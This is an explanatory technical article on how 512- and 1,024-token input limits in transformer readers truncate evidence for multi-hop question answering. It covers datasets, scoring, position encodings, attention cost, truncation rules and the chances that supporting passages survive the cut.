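# Context-window truncation in transformer readers: what happens when the evidence exceeds 512 or 1,024 tokens

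## Readers, multi-hop questions and the length of their evidence

Context-window truncation occurs when a language model's input is longer than the model can accept in one pass and the surrounding software drops the excess. In question answering, the dropped text may contain the answer or a fact needed to find it. The models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that interpret each piece of a text by relating it to the other pieces, an operation called attention. A reader is a transformer that takes a question and some passages and produces an answer. The passages supplied with a question, useful or not, are its evidence set.

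Between 2018 and 2021, the most widely used transformer readers accepted 512 or 1,024 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accepts up to 512. BART, a 2019 Facebook model that both reads and writes text, accepts up to 1,024. Both limits came from choices about design and memory. Later models accept far longer inputs, but some engineers still cap them to save memory or money. In *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) capped the inputs of a 14-billion-parameter reader at 3,072 tokens. They tested it on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need several passages, and the inputs for 140 of them exceeded the cap.

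### Tokens and the input limit

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Common English words usually stay whole, while rare names and technical terms break into pieces. As a rule of thumb, three words of English prose take four tokens, so 512 tokens hold a little under 400 words. Each model family has its own tokenizer and vocabulary, so the same paragraph can have different token counts for different models.

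The input limit covers the question as well as the evidence. A typical BERT reader's input consists of an opening marker, the question, a separator, the passages and a closing separator. With a 512-token limit and a 20-token question, 489 tokens remain for the evidence.

### Retrievers and readers

In the simplest setting the reader is given its passages, but in a working system a component called the retriever has to find them first. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built a typical pipeline over more than five million Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, an index narrowed the collection to at most 5,000 candidates. These were then ranked by bigram tf-idf, a score that rewards shared words and word pairs and gives rare ones more weight, and the ten best went to the reader. The retriever may miss a needed passage, or the reader may have no room for it. In *Longformer*, a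 paper on a transformer for long documents, Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) describe retrieving first and reading afterwards as a popular way around the 512-token limit for multi-hop questions, and warn that errors cascade from one stage to the next.

A span reader, one of the two main kinds of reader, marks the answer in the text. It scores every token as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then picks the best-scoring pair. Yes/no questions need a workaround because the passage seldom contains the word "yes". Yang and colleagues added a small classifier that chooses between yes, no and a span. *CogLTX* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a method for applying BERT to long texts, instead puts the words "yes" and "no" in the input beside the question, where the reader can mark them like any other span.

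A generative reader writes its answer one token at a time. If a name is missing from the input, a span reader cannot mark it, but a generative reader can still produce it from what it learned in training or by guessing. Liao and colleagues used generative readers, allowed them at most 32 new tokens and scored the first line. A reader they trained on questions alone, with no passages, scored 0.28 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answers on HotpotQA, against 0.75 with the full evidence set.

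### Multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more passages, and each fact is one hop. One question in HotpotQA is "Who is the director of the 2003 film which has scenes in it filmed ..." One passage describes the Quality Cafe as a defunct diner that appeared in several Hollywood films, including *Training Day* and *Old School*. Another describes *Old School* as a 2003 comedy directed by Todd Phillips.

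Neither passage is enough on its own, because the diner's passage lists films but no director, and the sentences about *Old School* do not mention the diner. The film title connects them, and Yang and colleagues call such a link a bridge entity. The date in the question also helps identify the film, since the diner's passage gives several titles and the film's own passage shows which of them came out in 2003. Ding and colleagues found that the two key sentences were more than 512 tokens apart when all the supplied passages were joined into one text. They had divided that text into 41 blocks of at most 63 tokens, and the sentence with the director's name was in the last one.

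Researchers define a hop in different ways. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion somewhat abstract and note that datasets differ widely as a result. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts hops as the number of contexts a reader needs, however many inference steps it takes to use them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, treat a hop as a reasoning step, in practice a simple question whose answer is used in a later one. The number of passages is the more useful count for studying truncation, because truncation removes passages.

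Some multi-hop questions have no chain. "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" needs two passages, which the reader can use in either order. Both passages are easy to find because the question names both men, whereas the title *Old School* appears nowhere in the Quality Cafe question. The difference shows in Yang and colleagues' results. When their reader had to work from retrieved paragraphs instead of a supplied set that always included the right ones, its answer score fell from 59 to 30 out of 100 on bridge questions, but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions.

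### Four datasets

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. Crowd workers wrote them while looking at pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. In the "distractor" setting, each question comes with its two supporting paragraphs and eight distractors retrieved by using the question as a search query, all in shuffled order. In the "full wiki" setting, the retriever has to search the whole encyclopedia. Yang and colleagues estimated from a sample of 100 that 6% of the test and development questions need only one of the two paragraphs.

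Trivedi and colleagues think some multi-hop questions can be answered without following every step. One HotpotQA question appears to require finding out that Kurt Vonnegut wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect* and then naming the satirical novel he is best known for. But the supplied paragraphs describe only one person as best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can skip the first step. Such shortcuts make the effect of truncation harder to measure, because a reader can lose a supporting passage and still answer correctly.

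*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia summaries and Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. Each question comes with ten paragraphs. Usually two of them support the answer and the rest are distractors, but a question that compares two things through a bridge entity, such as which of two films has the older director, needs four supporting paragraphs.

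Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue in response to the shortcuts. They joined simple questions into 24,814 chained or branching questions of two to four hops. They trained strong readers on the simple questions with the preceding answer blanked out, and discarded any question the readers could still answer. Each finished question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are supporting paragraphs from the pool of simple questions, which makes them hard to dismiss. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" takes three hops, from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. Trivedi and colleagues also discarded source paragraphs of more than 300 words so that the evidence would fit in the long-input transformers of the time. The dataset is still in use. *ConRAG* (2026), on inferring multi-hop relations efficiently, reports a validation set of 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405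 four-hop questions.

*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017) builds WikiHop on Wikidata facts and uses the fact that a linked article often states an answer that the starting article lacks. A query is a relation plus an entity (*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, 2019), and the reader picks the missing entity from a list of candidates. *Explore, Propose, and Assemble* (2019) puts the total at 51,000 queries. Each has 3 to 63 paragraphs and 2 to 79 candidates, and the candidates also take up input space. WikiHop does not mark the passages that form the reasoning chain, so it is hard to tell whether truncation removed evidence the reader needed.

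### How researchers score the answers

Exact match gives a point only when the predicted answer equals the reference answer, usually after lowercasing and removing punctuation and articles. MuSiQue lists accepted alternative answers, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still scores by exact match against them.

Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). A reader that answers "Phillips" when the reference is "Todd Phillips" has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2, an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of 0. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of "Barack Obama" and "President Barack Obama", which have an F1 of 0.8. Authors report F1 on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

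Supporting-fact F1 applies the same formula to evidence, comparing the sentences that the reader marks as its grounds with those the annotators marked. Joint F1 combines the two measures by multiplying precision with precision and recall with recall for each question:

$$P_{joint} = P_{ans} P_{sup}, \quad R_{joint} = R_{ans} R_{sup}, \quad F1_{joint} = \frac{2 P_{joint} R_{joint}}{P_{joint} + R_{joint}}$$

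Suppose the Quality Cafe question has two supporting sentences and truncation has removed the one about the diner. A reader that answers "Phillips" and marks the remaining sentence as support scores 0.67 on answer F1 and 0.67 on supporting-fact F1, but 0.4 on joint F1. Unlike answer F1, joint F1 therefore penalizes a lucky answer based on half the evidence.

The datasets do not all use these measures in the same way, so comparisons between papers can easily go wrong. Ho and colleagues multiply in a third factor for the Wikidata facts along the reasoning path. Trivedi and colleagues score support by whole paragraphs, and WikiHop results are reported as accuracy. On HotpotQA's distractor test set, Beltagy and colleagues' large model scores 81.3 on answer F1 and 73.2 on joint F1.

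### How long the evidence is

The table gives evidence lengths from three papers. The *Longformer* (2020) figures are for the supplied contexts. Liao and colleagues measured whole prompts for 300 validation questions per dataset. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured context lengths for a range of tasks in their paper on *TR-BERT*, a method for speeding up BERT by dropping tokens partway through the network.

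| Dataset | Passages per question | Average tokens | 95th percentile | Tokenizer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, distractor | 10 | 1,316 | 1,889 | RoBERTa | *Longformer* |
| HotpotQA, distractor | 10 | 1,485 | not given | Qwen2.5-Coder | Liao and colleagues |
| HotpotQA, full wiki | retrieved, number varies | 1,988 | 2,737 | BERT | Ye and colleagues |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 10 | 1,059 | not given | Qwen2.5-Coder | Liao and colleagues |
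| MuSiQue | 20 | 2,523 | not given | Qwen2.5-Coder | Liao and colleagues |
| WikiHop | 3 to 63 | 1,535 | 3,627 | RoBERTa | *Longformer* |
| WikiHop | 3 to 63 | 1,499 | 2,137 | BERT | Ye and colleagues |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1 | 152 | 275 | BERT | Ye and colleagues |

The average HotpotQA evidence set is more than two and a half times as long as a 512-token input and also exceeds 1,024 tokens. At roughly 130 tokens a paragraph, a 512-token reader can fit the question and three or four of the ten paragraphs. For MuSiQue it can fit about four of the 20, so it would have all the evidence for a four-hop question only if those were the four supporting paragraphs. 2WikiMultihopQA uses short Wikipedia summaries, and its evidence sets average close to 1,024 tokens, so a reader with BART's 1,024-token limit can probably take in many of them whole.

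The table gives three different averages for HotpotQA, and the tokenizer is only part of the reason. Liao and colleagues also counted the question and the prompt template, which accounts for some of the gap between 1,316 and 1,485. The 1,988 average is for different text, because Ye and colleagues used the full-wiki setting and joined the paragraphs that a retriever had found. Liao and colleagues cut 36 of their 300 MuSiQue prompts at 3,072 tokens, so the average of 2,523 is, if anything, too low. The two WikiHop averages agree, but the 95th percentiles differ by almost 1,500 tokens, which a change of tokenizer hardly explains.

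SQuAD, the Stanford reading benchmark on which the early transformer readers overtook human scores, was poorly suited to detecting the effects of truncation. Each question concerns a single paragraph, and most need only one sentence of it. Ye and colleagues ran SQuAD 2.0 with a maximum input of 384 tokens, and 95% of its paragraphs have 275 tokens or fewer. Beltagy and colleagues also point out that MRQA, a 2019 collection that put several question-answering datasets into one format, left out examples with long documents.

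Length alone does not make a dataset hard for a short-input reader. *Longformer* reports an average context of 6,589 tokens for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with Wikipedia articles as evidence. That is five times HotpotQA's average, but a short passage of the article is often enough to answer the question. The Quality Cafe question requires both the diner and the director, and no 512 consecutive tokens of its evidence include both.

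## Where the 512- and 1,024-token limits come from

BERT cannot read a 513th token because it has no position vector for one. Google could have trained it with more, but attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of comparisons. Ding and colleagues call the missing vectors the "direct and superficial" obstacle to long texts and treat memory as the serious one. Reading longer inputs requires both more position vectors and enough memory to run attention over them.

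### Position tables

Attention on its own ignores word order. If you shuffled the words of a sentence, each word would still draw on the same words with the same weights. Transformers therefore need a position encoding, which gives the network each token's position. *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (Liang, 2021) describes BERT's version. For each token, the network adds three vectors: one for the word piece, one that marks it as part of the first or second text (in question answering, the question or the passages), and one for its position. The position vectors are stored in a table with one row per position, and the network learns their values during training.

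The table of position vectors is so small that storage doesn't explain the limit. In BERT-Base, the smaller of the two original models, each row has 768 numbers, so 512 rows come to 393,216, about 0.4% of the model's 110 million parameters. But a row is useful only after training has adjusted it, and only texts long enough to reach that row can do so. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that they trained on 128-token sequences for 90% of their million steps, because longer ones take disproportionately more computation, and switched to 512 tokens for the last 10% so that the model could learn its position vectors. Rows 129 to 512 were therefore trained only in the final 100,000 steps, and a 513th row would not have been trained at all.

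The 512-token limit probably came from OpenAI's first GPT model. Devlin and colleagues deliberately kept many of BERT's design choices close to GPT's so that they could compare the two. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) doubled the input to 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The tutorial *Learned Positional Encodings* lists both GPT models as users of learned position tables.

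RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 retraining of BERT, kept the 512-token limit, while BART has 1,024 positions. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.configuration_bart* also gives BART two extra rows of learned position embeddings, which do not lengthen the text it can read. *Neural Databases* (Thorne, Yazdani and colleagues, 2020) describes a maximum of 512 or 1,024 tokens as common. Thorne and colleagues wanted a transformer to answer queries over thousands of stored sentences, but because of the limit, they had to run many copies of the model on small sets of sentences.

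Two models with the same limit can have different amounts of room for evidence. GPT-2 puts its input and output in a single sequence, so the question, the passages and the answer share its 1,024 positions. BART has a separate encoder for the input and decoder for the output, each with its own positions, so a long answer doesn't reduce the room for evidence.

A transformer does not have to look its positions up in a table. The original one, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built for translation, computes them with a fixed formula:

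$$PE_{(pos,2i)} = \sin\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right), \quad PE_{(pos,2i+1)} = \cos\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right)$$

Here *pos* is the position, *d* is the width of the vector and *i* numbers its sine-cosine pairs. The formula gives a value for any position, whether 5 or 5,000. Vaswani and colleagues also tried a learned table and got nearly identical translation scores. They preferred the formula because it might let the model handle sequences longer than any in its training. BERT uses a learned table, so it can't be extended to longer sequences in this way.

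### The cost of comparing every pair

From each token's vector the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, with one row per token, they enter this formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrix product QKᵀ gives one score for each pair of tokens, the dot product of a query and a key. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax then turns each token's row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values.

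This design suits multi-hop questions. If the passages about the Quality Cafe and about *Old School* are both in the input, the film's name in one can attend directly to the same name in the other, however far apart they are. Vaswani and colleagues contrast this with older recurrent networks, which process tokens one at a time, so information has to pass through every step in between.

Self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens. An input of 512 tokens has 512 × 512 = 262,144 scores, and one of 1,024 tokens has 1,048,576. The average HotpotQA evidence set, at 1,316 tokens, would need about 1.7 million, and the average MuSiQue set, at 2,523 tokens, about 6.4 million.

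Those counts are for one head in one layer. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues put the total computation close to that of a single full-width head, because each head works with shorter vectors. But the number of scores still grows with the number of heads, since each head fills its own table. BERT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads and computes 37.7 million scores for a 512-token input. BERT-Large, with 24 layers of 16 heads, computes 100.7 million.

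*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the time for one attention layer as O(n²d + nd²), where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of the token vectors, queries and keys. The second term is the time to compute the queries, keys and values, and it grows linearly with n. The two terms are about equal when n equals d, which is 768 in BERT-Base. The first term, which is quadratic in n, dominates for a set of ten paragraphs but adds little for a 30-token sentence in translation. Vaswani and colleagues mostly worked with sequences shorter than their vector width.

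*Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the notes accompanying Google's BERT code, compares two training batches with the same number of tokens, one with 64 sequences of 512 and the other with 256 sequences of 128. Most of the network does the same amount of computation on both, but the long sequences need 16.8 million attention scores per head and layer, compared with 4.2 million for the short ones.

### Memory in training

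Memory usually limits text length before running time does, especially in training. When a model is only answering questions, it can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. Training software normally keeps them all to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Ding and colleagues reported in 2020 that BERT-Large needs about 14.6 GB to train on a single 1,500-token text, more than the 11 GB on the RTX 2080 Ti, a common graphics card of the time.

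By a rough calculation, attention takes almost half of that memory if the software keeps both the raw scores and the weights that the softmax makes from them. At 1,500 tokens, each head has 2.25 million scores, so the 384 heads of BERT-Large have 864 million. At four bytes each, the scores fill 3.5 GB, and the scores and weights together fill 6.9 GB. At 512 tokens, the two together fill 0.8 GB.

Google's notes give the largest training batch that fit on a 12 GB card in 2018, by sequence length:

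| Tokens per sequence | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 12 |
| 128 | 32 | 6 |
| 256 | 16 | 2 |
| 320 | 14 | 1 |
| 384 | 12 | 0 |
| 512 | 6 | 0 |

The zeros mean that BERT-Large could not train on even one 384-token text. This seems inconsistent with Ding and colleagues' 14.6 GB for a 1,500-token text, which has 15 times as many token pairs. The software probably explains much of the difference. Google measured with an early version of TensorFlow and the Adam optimizer, which keeps two extra numbers for every parameter. Figures like these hold for one setup, and later software and larger cards have changed them considerably. But the table shows that in 2018 many researchers lacked the memory to use even the 512 tokens that BERT allowed.

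### Hard limits, training lengths and settings

A model with a learned table of position embeddings has a hard limit because it has no embedding for positions past the table's last row. Other models can run on inputs longer than those they trained on, but may not process them well. Sometimes the limit is only a setting that an engineer chose and can change.

| Model | Position encoding | Tokens | What sets the number |
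|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | learned table | 512 | last row |
| BERT (2018) | learned table | 512 | last row |
| RoBERTa (2019) | learned table | 512 | last row |
| GPT-2 (2019) | learned table | 1,024 | last row |
| BART (2019) | learned table | 1,024 | last row |
| T5 (2019) | relative | 512 | training length |
| ModernBERT (2024) | rotary | 8,192 | training length |
| Laya | rotary, from ModernBERT | 512 | configuration file |

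T5, a Google model that reads and writes text, has no 512-row position table, although it often appears in lists of 512-token models. It encodes the distance between two tokens instead of each token's absolute position. Each attention head has 32 learned numbers and adds one to each attention score, depending on the distance. Nearby distances have their own numbers, longer distances share numbers, and all distances beyond 128 tokens have the same number. T5 can therefore take a 1,316-token HotpotQA evidence set whole if there is enough memory. However, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, describes pre-training and fine-tuning at a maximum of 512 tokens. In a single layer, the encoding also does not distinguish a passage 200 tokens away from one 2,000 tokens away.

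Engineers were already capping inputs below the hard limit of 512 tokens in 2018. According to Google's notes, users can go up to 512 but will probably want a shorter length to save memory and run faster. The recipe for training BERT-Base on SQuAD uses 384 tokens and batches of 12, the largest batch listed for that length in the table above.

Laya is a small classifier that takes a multiple-choice question and a text and returns a probability for each option. Its released English version reads at most 512 tokens, although it is built on ModernBERT, which encodes positions by rotating vectors instead of looking them up and was trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and Kevin T (2026) consider the limit a configuration choice, since the number is in a settings file and a user can override it for a single call.

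The question and answer options also count toward the 512 tokens. In the five tasks that Khan and Kevin T studied, the question and options took 26 to 67 tokens, which left between 444 and 485 for the text. The software lets them take up to 192, which leaves only 319. Text that doesn't fit is dropped without warning, and accuracy on questions whose evidence was dropped is no better than guessing.

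A low setting can still make sense. Khan and Kevin T timed full batches of eight texts on a shared graphics card and found that a batch took 206 milliseconds at 512 tokens and 2,971 at 4,096. Eight times the length took about 14 times as long, far less than the 64-fold growth in token pairs, partly because some of ModernBERT's layers attend only to nearby tokens. A high setting also adds almost no time when the texts are short, because the computation depends on the tokens actually present. The 512-token default therefore saves time only on the texts that it truncates.

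Memory still pushes the cap down during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. Khan and Kevin T fine-tuned Laya twice on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, once with a cap of 512 tokens and once with 1,024. For the longer cap, they processed four texts at a time instead of eight and summed the gradients over twice as many batches before each update, which kept the effective batch size at 64. Even at 1,024 tokens, at least 1.4% of the training texts, about 50 of 3,579, were too long to fit whole.

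Short limits also remain in the components that choose evidence for the reader. BERT is still a common building block in 2026, and components built on it inherit its position table. The English E5 and BGE embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for a search index, date from 2022 and 2023 and read at most 512 tokens. Many rerankers, models that score a question and a passage together to improve on the first search, have the same limit. This is seldom a problem for them because they read one passage at a time.

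## How truncation works and which passages it removes

Software truncates an input after tokenizing it, so the cut falls at a token count, often in the middle of a passage and sometimes in the middle of a word. The tokenizer turns the question and the joined passages into two lists of tokens. The software then works out how much room the evidence has:

$$\text{room} = \text{input limit} - \text{question tokens} - \text{special tokens}$$

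The token limit covers the question, the evidence and the special tokens that open, divide and close the input. The software copies evidence tokens into the remaining space in their original order and drops any that don't fit. A 27-token question and BERT's three special tokens leave 482 tokens for evidence under a 512-token limit and 994 under a 1,024-token limit.

Laya, the small multiple-choice classifier, follows the same steps with a few extra rules. According to Khan and Kevin T, it shortens any answer option longer than 48 tokens before measuring the length of the question and options. It stops with an error if the question and options would leave no room for text.

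With a generative reader, the effect of truncation depends on whether the software cuts the evidence or the finished prompt. The template that Liao and colleagues used puts the question first, then the evidence, then the word "Answer:". Cutting the end of that prompt would delete the cue to answer along with the last passages, and cutting the start would delete the question. A developer can avoid both problems by shortening the evidence before building the prompt.

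### Which tokens to drop

Truncation usually keeps the beginning of a text. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Truncation strategy for long text documents*, eirikdahlen asked whether the truncation option kept the first 512 tokens or the 512 most informative ones. Each document held one person's collected tweets, and the average length was 28,000 tokens. The answer was that the software drops everything past the limit, so BERT would read less than 2% of an average document.

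Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) compared three truncation rules in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, assuming that an article's key information is usually at its beginning and end. With 510 tokens available, they kept the first 510, the last 510, or the first 128 and the last 382. Keeping both ends gave the lowest error on two datasets. On IMDb film reviews, the error rates were 5.63% for the beginning, 5.44% for the end and 5.42% for both. On Chinese news articles from Sogou, they were 2.58%, 3.17% and 2.43%. The best and worst rules differed by only about 50 of 25,000 reviews and 44 of 6,000 articles, partly because only 13% of the reviews and 46% of the articles were longer than 512 tokens.

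Supporting passages in a multi-hop evidence set have no predictable position. HotpotQA's distractor setting, for example, shuffles the ten paragraphs, so a supporting passage is as likely to be fifth as first. The table applies each truncation rule to ten passages of 145 tokens each, about the HotpotQA average, with room for 482 tokens in total.

| Rule | Passages kept whole | Fragments kept |
|---|---|---|
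| Cut the end | 1, 2, 3 | first 47 tokens of 4 |
| Cut the start | 8, 9, 10 | last 47 tokens of 7 |
| Keep head and tail, half each | 1, 10 | first 96 tokens of 2, last 96 of 9 |
| Keep head and tail, a quarter and three quarters | 9, 10 | first 120 tokens of 1, last 72 of 8 |
| Trim every passage equally | none | first 48 tokens of all ten |

Keeping both ends of the evidence takes two cuts instead of one, and each cut can split a passage. Here it leaves two whole passages instead of three. It can help when the two facts are far apart. In the Quality Cafe question, the sentence naming the director is at the very end of the evidence, so cutting the end always removes it. Cutting the start keeps that sentence but removes the diner's passage, which is more than 512 tokens earlier. Keeping both ends would save both facts only if the diner's passage were close to the beginning.

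Trimming every passage equally to 48 tokens, or about 36 words, often leaves only the opening sentence or two of each. This can work for encyclopedia paragraphs, which tend to open with a definition, but it fails whenever the needed fact comes later.

Khan and Kevin T tested some of these rules on Laya with documents of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens, placing the decisive text at seven different positions. Cutting the end gave 28% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Cutting the start gave 32%, and keeping both ends gave 33% or 34%, depending on the split. Cutting the end worked well only when the decisive text was at the start of the document, and cutting the start worked well only when that text was at the end. None of these rules kept the middle. The three better rules scored so closely that their order is uncertain.

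When the input consists of two texts, the "longest_first" option described in Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* removes one token at a time from whichever text is longer at that moment. With a 20-token question and 1,316 tokens of evidence, this cuts only the end of the evidence. But the question can lose tokens if it includes a long list of candidate answers, as it may in WikiHop. Suppose that the question and candidates take 300 tokens, the evidence takes 1,000, and 509 are available for both. The evidence shrinks to 300 tokens, and then the two texts shrink together to about 254 each. The question loses about 45 tokens, possibly including the correct candidate. The option "only_second" prevents this by cutting only the second text, which is normally the evidence.

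### What software does with an input that is too long

Software may pass on an over-long input uncut, cut it silently or refuse it. Hugging Face's tokenizers do not truncate by default, and the documentation for version 5.8.1 of the library warns that their output can be longer than the model accepts. In the forum thread *Truncating sequence*, a user with a 516-token text got a message that running it through the model "will result in indexing errors". The same user saw no error when running sentiment analysis instead, so the behavior depends on the tool built around the tokenizer as well as on the tokenizer.

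A developer who ignores the message may see the program crash later. A reply in *Fine-tuning throws "index out of range in self"* explains that this error usually means the input is longer than the model's limit. With BERT, the error occurs because the program tries to read a 513th row from a table of 512. The developer at least learns from the crash that the input was too long.

Turning on truncation prevents the crash but usually leaves no sign of a problem. The tokenizer returns the dropped tokens and their number only if the developer requests them, and with "longest_first" and a pair of texts, that request raises an error. Truncating to the model's maximum length cuts nothing if the tokenizer's files don't record that length, because the library then sets it to 10³⁰ tokens.

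Sentence Transformers, a library for turning texts into vectors for search, truncates by default. According to Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings*, it keeps the first tokens of a long text, up to a maximum stored with each model. That maximum is 256 for the popular search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. In *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, a user complained that the model truncates text without any message. The reply was that the setting is deliberate, because the model trained on texts of about that length and does not automatically work well on longer ones. A 145-token HotpotQA paragraph fits within the limit, but a search index built with this model represents a 600-token passage by less than half of its text, so a search for something in the rest may miss the passage.

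Laya returns a flag that is true whenever it has shortened the text. The flag depends only on length and does not indicate which text was removed. In Khan and Kevin T's main test, the decisive text was still fully visible in two thirds of the flagged cases. They note that this proportion reflects how they built the test documents, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use.

Services that run large models tend to reject requests that exceed the model's limit. According to the reference for OpenAI's Ruby library, such requests fail with a 400 error by default. The alternative setting, "auto", drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, so a developer who supplied the passages in an early message could lose them while the latest question remains. In the thread *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, one user reports that "auto" cut anything over about 75,000 tokens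 down to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models in use. This is a single report, with no explanation from OpenAI.

An error for overlong input is easier to notice than silent truncation, but its cause is not always clear. A user in the thread *Responses API* kept receiving the error "context_length_exceeded" although the instructions were only 7,000 characters long and the messages were short. The user suspected the file-search tool or the stored conversation history, both of which can add text the developer never typed.

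### The chance that every supporting passage survives

Suppose that an evidence set has n passages of equal length in random order, that the first k fit whole, and that the answer needs h of them. The h supporting passages are equally likely to occupy any h of the n places, so there are C(n,h) possible arrangements, where C(n,h) is the number of ways to choose h things from n. In C(k,h) of these, all the supporting passages are among the first k. The chance that they all survive is therefore

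$$P = \frac{\binom{k}{h}}{\binom{n}{h}}$$

Each HotpotQA question comes with 10 passages (n = 10), two of which contain the evidence (h = 2). At 145 tokens per passage, a 512-token limit leaves 482 tokens of room, enough for three passages, and the chance that both evidence passages are kept is 3/45, or 6.7%. A 1,024-token limit leaves 994 tokens, enough for six passages, and the chance rises to 15/45, or 33.3%. Doubling the limit makes the chance five times as high because both passages have to fall within the part that is kept.

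The table repeats the calculation for three datasets, with 30 tokens set aside for the question and special tokens in each case. The passage lengths are rough estimates based on Liao and colleagues' average prompt lengths.

| Dataset | Passages | Tokens each | Needed | Fit at 512 | All survive | Fit at 1,024 | All survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 10 | 145 | 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 6 | 33.3% |
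| 2WikiMultihopQA | 10 | 103 | 2 | 4 | 13.3% | 9 | 80.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 10 | 103 | 4 | 4 | 0.5% | 9 | 60.0% |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 126 | 2 | 3 | 1.6% | 7 | 11.1% |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 126 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 7 | 3.1% |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 126 | 4 | 3 | 0% | 7 | 0.7% |

Only three passages fit in 512 tokens, so a four-hop MuSiQue question cannot keep all its supporting passages. At 1,024 tokens, the chance that a MuSiQue question keeps all its supporting passages is 6.8%, averaged over the two-, three- and four-hop questions in the validation set.

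These figures are sensitive to passage length because k has to be a whole number. The 145 tokens for HotpotQA come from the Qwen tokenizer. RoBERTa's tokenizer gives about 130, so seven passages fit at 1,024 tokens and the chance rises from 33.3% to 46.7%. Three passages still fit at 512 tokens, so the chance there doesn't change.

The formula also treats a passage split by the cut as lost. At 1,024 tokens, the seventh HotpotQA passage keeps 124 of its 145 tokens and probably still contains the needed sentence. If it counts as surviving, the chance is again 46.7%. At 512 tokens, the fourth passage keeps only 47 tokens. Counting it would raise the chance from 6.7% to 13.3%, but the higher figure is better read as an upper bound.

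Real passages also vary in length. Some HotpotQA evidence sets are shorter than 1,024 tokens and fit in full, while others lose more than the average suggests. The formula also treats every annotated passage as necessary, but some questions can be answered without all of them, so the chance of a correct answer is higher than the formula's estimate of the chance of keeping the evidence.

### Ranking the passages before the cut

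Random order is the worst realistic case, since most systems can estimate which passages are relevant. If a ranker sorts the passages by estimated relevance and the software then cuts the end, the supporting passages are more likely to remain. The formula for random order no longer applies, so researchers instead measure complete-support recall at k, the share of questions for which the ranker places every supporting passage among the first k.

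Liao and colleagues measured it for BM25, a ranking method based on shared words, and for a cross-encoder, a type of reranker. They also trained versions of the cross-encoder on each dataset's labels for supporting passages. The random-order column below comes from the formula. Its MuSiQue value uses the validation set's mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions, and its 2WikiMultihopQA value is an upper bound because some questions need four passages.

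| Dataset | Passages kept | Random order | BM25 | Cross-encoder | Cross-encoder trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 of 10 | 22.2% | 70.2% | 76.4% | 94.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 5 of 10 | at most 22.2% | 53.4% | 59.7% | 95.9% |
| MuSiQue | 5 of 20 | 3.0% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| MuSiQue | 10 of 20 | 16.3% | 41.2% | 52.7% | not given |

A 1,024-token reader has room for six HotpotQA passages. If BM25 ranked the passages, the reader would have all the supporting evidence for at least 70% of questions, compared with 33% in random order. For MuSiQue, where seven passages fit, BM25 would raise the share from 7% to between 21% and 41%. Ranking by simple word matching therefore helps far more than doubling the input limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens does for shuffled passages, but it still leaves most MuSiQue questions without the full chain of evidence.

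The passage order determines which end of the input the software should cut. Some developers put the best passage last, next to the question. The software must then cut from the start, because cutting from the end would remove the passages that the ranker rated highest.

### Oracle scores

An oracle score is the best score any reader could get from the text that remains after truncation. It separates the questions that truncation has made unanswerable from those the reader gets wrong even though the answer is still in the text.

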